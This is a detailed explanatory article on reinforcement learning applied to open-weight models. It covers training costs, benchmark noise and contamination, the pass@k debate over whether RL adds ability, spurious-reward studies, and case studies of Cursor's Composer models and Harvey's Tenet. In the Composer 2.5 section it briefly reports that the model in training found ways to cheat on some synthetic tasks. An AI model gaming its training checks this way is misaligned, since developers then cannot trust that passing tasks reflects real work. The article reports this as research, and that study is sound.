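Every outside project in the table relied on pretraining that someone else had paid for. DeepSeek spent about 20 times as much on its base model as on turning it into R1. Pan and colleagues got their base model for free, and their $30 is the price of repeating a run that already works, excluding the researchers' time and their experiments with other models. The $4,500 for DeepScaleR leaves out Alibaba's pretraining and DeepSeek's work on R1, which the starting model was trained to imitate.

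DeepSeek's own cost reporting also has gaps. According to Tom's Hardware, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert said the roughly $5 million then quoted for the base model omitted staff and infrastructure. He estimated the company's annual operating costs at between $500 million and more than $1 billion.

The $30 figure is a reasonable guide to the cost of adding a narrow skill to a small open-weight model, because an outside trainer gets the pretraining for free. It doesn't mean that anyone can build a reasoning model for $30.

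These prices date from early 2025, so a better estimate for late 2026 would multiply the GPU-hours by the current rental price. Luo and colleagues paid about $1.18 per A100 hour. At $1 to $3 an hour, the DeepScaleR run would cost between $3,800 and $11,400, and TinyZero would cost less than $100 even at three times its original price. Newer GPUs would need fewer hours.

The largest runs are now much bigger. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), also from Prime Intellect, describes SFT and RL on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The RL used up to 512 H200 GPUs. DeepSeek used the same number of GPUs for R1, though they were an older type, so this was no longer a cheap run. Prime Intellect released the model, its software, the full training recipe and a large collection of environments, so later trainers can skip some of the hardest preparation.

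Community training has reached at least 106 billion parameters, more than three times the size of INTELLECT-2. Cursor, with a company's budget, has trained a model about ten times that size. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero's approach at a trillion parameters, so the method has not run into a limit on size.

### The method without the breadth

TinyZero and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced R1-Zero's central finding. RL with a simple automatic check raised scores or produced new problem-solving behaviour in models that had received no examples of long reasoning. Responses grew longer and models began to check their own work, as DeepSeek had reported. Partway through one Open-Reasoner-Zero run, reward and response length suddenly began rising faster, and the researchers saw more rechecking in the outputs.

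None of the projects reproduced R1 itself. The best Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored about 30 points below the full-size R1-Zero on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek gave R1 further training for readability, helpfulness and harmlessness. The outside projects concentrated on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Luo and colleagues base their claim that DeepScaleR surpassed o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

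Some of the gains transferred to other subjects. The 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero rose from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test that demands more reasoning than the older MMLU. Alibaba's instruction-following version of the same base model scored 69.2%. On MMLU, which depends more on recall, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.9%. This suggests that the model made better use of knowledge it already had. Narrow training can also slightly reduce performance on other tasks. INTELLECT-2 scored 81.5% on a test of following instructions, down from 83.4% for QwQ. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on mathematics and code.

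By late 2026, the leading models have far surpassed these AIME scores, so the scores matter mainly as history. It still matters how much of each gain was real.

### Noise in the scores

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which affects the tokens a model samples. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points. Running one model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, could change scores by up to 15 points.

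Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested a range of published models on six sets of mathematics problems, using ten seeds for the smallest sets. The developers of Open-RS, another family of models trained from the distilled 1.5B model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Several other models had improved on AIME 2024 but gained much less on AIME 2025, a sign of overfitting to the older test.

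DeepScaleR held up better, although its AIME 2024 score was 6 points lower than Luo and colleagues had reported. The standard deviation between runs was 6.6 points for DeepScaleR and 4.8 for its starting model, so a single run of each could easily have shown no gain, or a gain of 16 points. Averaged over ten runs, the gain was 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6, which is unlikely to be sampling luck. INTELLECT-2's gain of 2.2 points is less than one AIME question and deserves little weight.

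The Open-Reasoner-Zero result was the most reliable. When retested, the 7B model scored close to its developers' published results and beat Alibaba's instruction-following version on five of the six tests.

### Test questions in the training data

All five outside projects built on Qwen2.5 or on models derived from it, and Qwen2.5's training data included some of the tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

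The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which Hu and colleagues used, had memorised less, but it still completed the text of 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 13.3% of those from AIME 2024. Luo and colleagues had checked that their training problems did not overlap with their tests, but they could not remove any test problems that Alibaba had included in pretraining.

A model that has memorised a test can raise its score by learning to retrieve the answers. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the score the model already got without the official chat template. They also found that even random rewards could raise its MATH-500 score.

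Contamination does not explain all the gains. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not. In the retests on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, DeepScaleR rose from 22.3% to 30.3% and the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero from 0.0% to 15.7%. Contamination is also less of a concern for TinyZero, because Countdown uses random numbers and offers little to memorise.

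Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared DeepScaleR with its starting model when each had several attempts at a question. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points with one attempt, but by only 0.2 points when a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Most of its improvement on that test therefore came from more consistently solving problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time. On AIME 2025, about half of the lead remained with ten attempts.

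## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is there

On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9 points with one attempt per question and by almost nothing with ten. Researchers who want to know whether RL teaches a model anything new look for this pattern using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

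$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem (its pass@1) from 5% to 50%. The original model's chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64) was already 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, so a user willing to make 64 attempts would almost always have got a solution without RL. If the original model had no chance of solving the problem and RL taught it to, giving the original more attempts would not close the gap.

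Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. They make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of k attempts contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

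### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, along with programming models and one that reasons about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On one set of problems, a 32B base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

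The team also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. On the easier MATH-500, all six RL algorithms compared finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. The results therefore show that long training on a fixed set of 2,000 problems can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but not that RL always does.

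A model given a thousand attempts at AIME could guess some answers correctly, since every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found that it had reached the answer by valid reasoning in at least one attempt on five of six problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems in all. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

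By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's outputs stayed well above its base model at every k. This fits the retests of small reasoning models, in which distillation from R1 added more than RL did.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, and its true success rate is about the same. Its pass@256 is then already almost 100%, and more training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise it. Further training instead concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours, and it can lose rarer approaches that it needed for other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems 20 times, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to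 70.6%.

### Evidence of new solutions

Researchers at NVIDIA came to a different conclusion in ProRL (2025), which reports solutions the base model did not reach. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), proponents of this view argue that RL can discover new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar enough and the training is long enough.

But tests can only show that a model did not solve a problem within some number of attempts. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. If RL then raises the chance to 5%, the problem will look newly solvable, although the model could already solve it occasionally.

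Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A total score shows only the net loss. They then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so they gave every wrong answer a negative reward without comparing it with the others. This makes the failed answers less likely and alternatives more likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests.

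A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 after standard GRPO. The difference is a few problems, on one 7B model trained only on mathematics, but it suggests that some of the narrowing comes from how people usually run RL and that a careful outside trainer could avoid it.

The effect of RL also seems to depend on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first had supervised training on solutions to the same questions, RL mainly improved pass@1. The researchers suspect that the supervised stage had already shown the model what it would otherwise have discovered during RL. The gain at 32 attempts doesn't settle whether RL added ability, because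 base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with RL-trained ones.

Cursor's evidence comes from a much larger model and from agentic work. During RL on Composer 2, the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) rose together on held-out tasks and on Cursor's own benchmark. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* interprets this as the model reaching more correct solutions, rather than only getting better at choosing among those it already had. The strength of this evidence depends on K, because trained models usually outscore their base models at small K anyway.

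Two features of Cursor's run may help explain the result. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, whereas the losses Chen and colleagues measured built up over repeated passes. Cursor also did extra pretraining on code before RL, so the model started RL with more coding ability than the weights Moonshot AI released. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical RL. Versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

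### Agents that take many steps

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on 100 questions that each required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems with GRPO and gave each version of the model 64 attempts at each question. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 problems, solved 73.

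Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but the counts are too small to support that. The RL model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Its single-attempt score also fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since the RL model solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

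In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage. Across four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries, RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased. To find out why, the researchers put a base model (Qwen3-4B) and its RL-trained version in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next actions.

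| Measure | Programming | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose the better action | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's next step was no better than the base model's and often slightly worse. The trained model's lead came from recovering better from errors. Recovery takes extra turns, so the lead shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed only a few turns.

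Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a fairly high probability to most of the trained model's individual actions, but would very rarely have produced the whole successful sequence. So Yue and colleagues can be right that RL draws on behaviour the base model already has, even if an RL-trained agent completes tasks that the base model fails in any practical number of attempts. RL has more room to produce such gains on a long task than on a single mathematics answer.

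### Rewards that carry no information

If RL brings out existing ability, a poor reward might work nearly as well as a good one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards, changing nothing else, on the problems that Luo and colleagues had collected for DeepScaleR. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
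|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| Agreement with a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, generally stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo improved significantly only with correct ones. Even for the Qwen model, useless rewards had far less effect on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

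The researchers noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. RL with any of the useless rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more. But the increase in code can't explain the whole gain. If answers with code had stayed as accurate as before, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-toss reward.

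Shao and colleagues argue in their 2026 revision that random rewards can favour one behaviour over another because of the clipping in GRPO. A token that starts at 90% can never reach the usual upper limit of 1.2 times its old probability, so clipping never stops increases, but it does stop decreases at 72%. Random updates therefore don't quite cancel out, and on balance they strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

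Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to memorised test questions. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers a third explanation, in which clipping has too little effect to account for the gains and the strength of the starting model matters more. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems as well. It trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of a problem, and rewarded the responses at random. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no mathematics problems and no information about correct answers, so it can only have brought out something the models already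 had. Model family alone also can't explain which models benefit, since OLMo and Llama had gained little from random rewards in the earlier study.

The experiment suggests a control for claims about dangerous capability. Before crediting an increase to what a model learned from its tasks, a researcher could train a second copy with random rewards and see how much of the increase remains. Better prompting is another control, and it requires no extra training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that several RL studies, including *Spurious Rewards*, compared their results with starting scores that were too low. They argue that RL should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples.

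### Why reliability is enough to matter

For someone assessing risk, it often makes little difference whether RL added ability or made existing ability more reliable. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a failure at any step ruins it. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task about 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes it about 55% of the time. The second agent needs about two attempts per success. The first needs about 24, as well as a user who can tell which attempt worked, and it is nearly useless if the task allows only one attempt.

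This arithmetic also makes the two kinds of improvement hard to tell apart. If an agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the task about twice in 100,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is only 0.6%. An evaluator would reasonably record that it can't do the task. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, at least one success in 256 attempts becomes almost certain. The evaluator would then see a new capability, although the agent could already do every step most of the time.

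Real agents don't fit this calculation exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes. Given enough turns, an agent that gets 90% of its steps right and recovers from 80% of its errors does as well as one that gets 98% right. This is closer to what Zhu and colleagues observed. They warn that such an agent remains unsafe for irreversible actions, such as some financial transactions. Malicious users face the same limit on tasks where a mistake can't be corrected.

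### When the difference does matter

RL has almost nothing to reinforce if a task depends on a fact that the model never learned and is unlikely to guess. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists distillation, search and tools among the ways to supply what is missing.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering pretraining data as a hard-to-remove safeguard for open-weight models. Filtering should work best against downstream RL when the outside trainer has only tasks and an answer checker. Someone with the missing documents can train the model on them before RL, or give the model a search tool and use RL to make it better at using what it finds.

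The distinction also affects what a developer can learn before releasing a model. If RL mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones, giving the model hundreds of attempts should show roughly how well it could perform after training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) offers some support for this. It proposes using pass@k at large k to predict which of several supervised checkpoints will score best after RL, without running the RL.

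Predicting gains on particular problems is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) took two base models and tried to predict which problems a new post-training run would improve. The best predictor was another post-trained version of the same base model, whose gains had correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 with those of the new run. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. A larger model's success rate (0.38 and 0.22) and the best signal from the base model itself were both less predictive.

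Evaluators have no such versions of a newly released model to consult, and the model may fail every one of many attempts at a long agentic task even when modest training would let it succeed sometimes. Repeated sampling can therefore show that a model is already dangerous, but repeated failure is weak evidence that it will stay safe after RL. Training a copy before release gives better evidence, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also recommends it.

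## Agentic gains in coding and legal models built on open weights

Most experiments on whether RL adds ability have used small models, short problems and academic budgets. Companies that sell AI products train much larger open-weight models on tasks that take hundreds of steps. Their models have improved a lot, but few of the companies measured what each part of the training contributed, because their goal was to build better products.

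### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 the base model, although *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the published weights as a post-trained checkpoint. Moonshot AI had therefore trained the model to reason, write code and use tools before Cursor began working on it.

Cursor began with continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. It used most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. It then trained the model with RL inside Cursor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and carries out its actions. The tasks imitated what Cursor's customers ask for, and later in the run Cursor chose harder ones more often, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the rollouts took.

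Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests, so it subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives it as

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 2, for example, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only 0.009, so the penalty strongly encourages the model to be brief on a simple request but does little to make it give up on a long one.

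Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2 in its own harness. On Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks from a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.7% for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where they fix reported faults in open-source software, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. The largest gain, from 36.0% to 61.3%, came on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions.

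CursorBench has advantages over the public tests. Its median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter. In one example, a user complains that a job was marked as failed after it had succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with production logs full of irrelevant warnings and trace the fault to a bug in the software that builds the program. Because the tasks come from private sessions, other developers are unlikely to have trained on them by accident.

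Composer 2 comes within 3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. However, CursorBench is the test that most resembles Composer 2's training, and outsiders can't run it. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 trails the score OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4 by 13 points, or by 5 if both models use Cursor's harness.

Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks to 0.7 points when measured against Moonshot AI's reported score for Kimi K2.5, 73.0%, which is nearly 8 points higher than the score Cursor measured. Cursor itself calls the two models similar on this benchmark. Someone using Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's editor would have noticed an improvement from the training, but someone who already had a harness that suited the model would have gained almost nothing on this kind of task. On Terminal-Bench, using Moonshot's figure of 50.8% for Kimi K2.5 reduces the gain by less, leaving 10.9 points.

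### A quarter of the compute

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that within hours of the launch, a developer intercepted a request from Cursor's software and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". He concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, replied on X on 20 March that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's training. He gave this as the reason the two models' scores differed so much. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger shared the post. Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor the same day in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The statement mentioned continued pretraining as well as RL, so the developer's description had left out a stage.

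If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, which means an outside trainer can now do most of the training. For DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, by contrast, the base model cost about 20 times as much as turning it into R1.

The figure still doesn't measure how much ability Cursor added. Robinson did not divide Cursor's share between continued pretraining and RL, or say whether it included generating rollouts. Generating rollouts can take several times as much compute as training on them, as it did for INTELLECT-2, so a company can use a lot of compute in RL while changing the weights only modestly. Nobody outside the two companies has checked the estimate.

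### More training on the same weights

Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint again for Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training had to rebuild it until the original tests passed. The model found ways to cheat on some of the synthetic tasks.

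The second major change dealt with mistakes that barely affect the final reward. For example, the model might call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message, and then complete the task with hundreds of correct calls. Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the probabilities the model assigned to its next tokens. It then trained the model to move towards the new probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method, a form of distillation from the model with the hint to the model without it, alongside ordinary RL.

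Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Multilingual score is 6.8 points above Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5, so the additional training produced a clear gain on a benchmark where Composer 2 had shown almost none.

Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. If that percentage and Robinson's measure the same things, the compute Cursor added grew from about 3 times the base model's compute to about 5.7 times.

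CursorBench scores are harder to follow because Cursor keeps changing the test. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3 but 52.2% on the harder version 3.1. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, an improvement of 11 points on the same test, although the best-known scores for the two models differ by only 2 points. Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% on version 3.2. Cursor has also trained Composer on interactions with real users and released improved checkpoints several times a day, so one model name can refer to different sets of weights.

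Outside testing supports Cursor's claim that Composer 2.5 is a strong coding agent. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose coding index combines three benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's tool and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's, both at their highest reasoning settings. When Artificial Analysis ran those two models in Cursor's tool, both scored lower than Composer 2.5. Each company's model does best in the tool it was built for, which makes it hard to compare the models on their own.

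Cursor is now moving away from open weights. The company behind it, which SpaceX has acquired, is training its next model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, used RL without the continued pretraining that complicates Cursor's results. It announced Tenet on 20 August 2026. The *Tenet Research Preview* describes the asynchronous RL that Harvey ran on Kimi K3 with Fireworks AI.

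Harvey built about 1,750 training environments. Each contained client documents and a request, averaging about 50 words, like one a law firm partner might give a junior colleague. The model had to find the legal issues scattered through the files and write a finished document. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers to invent the disputes and case files and to grade how well models reasoned through them. Harvey says it used no customer data.

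Harvey relied on detailed marking schemes because legal writing has no equivalent of a test suite. An average task had 50 pass-or-fail criteria, and another language model, Kimi K2.6, did the marking. The reward combined the proportion of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion. Among similar rollouts, shorter documents received a slightly higher reward.

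The algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole rollout, which in the notation of the GRPO formula is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/\lvert o_i\rvert}$$

This averages out fluctuations at individual tokens, which accumulate over long rollouts. Harvey still scaled advantages by the spread of scores within a group. Cursor had dropped this step because it magnifies trivial differences. To limit this effect, Harvey had the judge score nearly tied groups a second time.

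Harvey trained Tenet with a rank-64 LoRA adapter covering the whole network instead of updating all 2.8 trillion parameters. Each update used eight rollouts on each of eight tasks, and one pass of 150 updates required more than 10,000 rollouts. R1-Zero needed millions of rollouts, but a single Tenet rollout could run past 1,000 turns and use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Earlier LoRA experiments mostly trained small models on mathematics, so Tenet is evidence that an adapter can also improve a very large model at long agentic tasks.

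The run used about 150 Nvidia B300 GPUs over two months. If they were busy throughout, that is roughly 216,000 GPU-hours, more than the 147,000 DeepSeek needed for R1-Zero and R1, and on much newer hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the full weights by 27 July, less than four weeks before Harvey announced Tenet. Two months of training on K3 must therefore have started before the public release, so Harvey or Fireworks probably had early access, unless the two months include preparatory work on other models.

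### What Tenet gained

Harvey's main test is its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), on which a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks held out from training, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. Tenet cost slightly more to run per task ($5.92 versus $5.62), but because it passed more tasks, its cost per passed task was about $30, compared with $52 for Kimi K3.

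All-or-nothing scoring makes small improvements look large. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. A model that meets 95.7% of criteria would pass about 11% of tasks, and one that meets 96.8% would pass about 20%. On those assumptions, Tenet's pass rate could nearly double because it missed about a quarter fewer criteria. Real criteria are not independent, but Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows the same general pattern, with leading systems meeting roughly 90% to 96% of criteria and none passing more than 21% of tasks. A law firm may still care about the difference, since one missed clause can make a document unusable.

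Tenet also improved on two agentic benchmarks that Harvey had not used in training. On the corporate-law part of APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0% in Harvey's harness and Kimi K3 scored 67.5%, so the training added 6.5 points. Fireworks reports a larger rise, from 58.8% to 74.0%, because it uses the score Mercor published for Kimi K3 in Mercor's own harness. The other 8.7 points of that rise come from the change of harness.

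On Redline Bench, where models negotiate a contract over several turns, the score rose from 49.3% to 55.5%. Harvey used the standard harness and grading system from Crosby, the company that made the benchmark. Tenet had not trained on these tasks or in this harness, so the gain under a different grading system suggests that it learned more than just scoring well with Kimi K2.6, the judge used in its training.

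A third result deserves less weight because the gap between the models is equivalent to one task. On the 50 held-out tasks of LAB Contracts, which extends LAB to in-house lawyers' contract work, Tenet scored 11.3% and Kimi K3 scored 9.3%.

Harvey also checked whether the training had damaged the model's legal knowledge. Fireworks reports no significant decline on LegalBench, on two tests of reading contracts and merger agreements, or on an older Mercor test. The model's score on the hard questions in a test of professional reasoning rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey does not consider a significant improvement. These tests cover law and some finance, so they would not show whether Tenet became worse at mathematics or programming.

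### Several scores for Kimi K3

Vals, an evaluation company, measured Kimi K3's 10.8% on LAB, while Harvey measured Tenet's 19.7% itself. Harvey prefers Vals' scores because Vals' methods are the closest to its own. But Vals runs LAB on different infrastructure and with altered instructions for the judge, and Harvey gave Tenet an extra tool for declaring that it had finished.

Other evaluators got quite different results for the same model. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists Kimi K3 at 14.9%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) cites 26.7% from Artificial Analysis, which used a minimal harness and gave the model no special skills for producing documents. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by almost 16 points, while Tenet reported a gain of 9.

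Untrained Kimi K3's score of 26.7% and Tenet's 19.7% are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis used a different harness and, according to Harvey, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The tasks may also differ. Artificial Analysis describes its set as 120 private tasks, while Harvey refers to an official hold-out set without giving its size. Artificial Analysis has since revised its tasks and now gives no credit for work containing a serious invented fact, and it warns against comparing the new scores with the old.

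The harness and judge don't shift every model's score equally, so an evaluator can't correct for a change of harness by adjusting every score by the same amount. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2% with Artificial Analysis and 14.4% with Mercor, while Kimi K3's score nearly halved. On APEX-Agents, Harvey found that its own harness raised Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2.

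Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If Harvey's hold-out set also has about 120 tasks, Tenet passed roughly 11 more of them than Kimi K3. With one run of each model, and without adjusting for the shared tasks, that difference is just under two standard errors. The gain is probably real, especially given the Redline Bench result, but its size is uncertain. Several repeated tests of both models on the same tasks, with the same harness and judge, would provide the most convincing evidence.

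### Other models from Harvey and Cognition

In another project, Harvey separated the effect of the harness from that of training more clearly. The task was to review the documents for a company acquisition, which can run to 80 million tokens. No ordinary setup met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, a harness that let it search the documents with code and delegate reading to other agents. With this harness, the model met 46.1% of the criteria. Supervised training on its own most thorough attempts then raised the score to 60.1%, mainly because the model learned to delegate more.

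This method, picking a model's best attempts and imitating them, has much in common with RL but is not RL. The 14-point gain suggests that an outside trainer can sometimes get a large agentic improvement with a simpler method than RL. The score counts individual criteria, so it isn't comparable with the pass rate for Tenet.

Harvey also worked with the company Engram to teach a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the contents of a fictional law firm's files. The training combined written notes, distillation and RL on data the model generated itself. Harvey reports that the proportion of criteria met rose by more than 15% and that the model used 58% fewer tokens on completed tasks. Because the trainer had the documents, the training could supply facts that RL with an answer checker alone could not.

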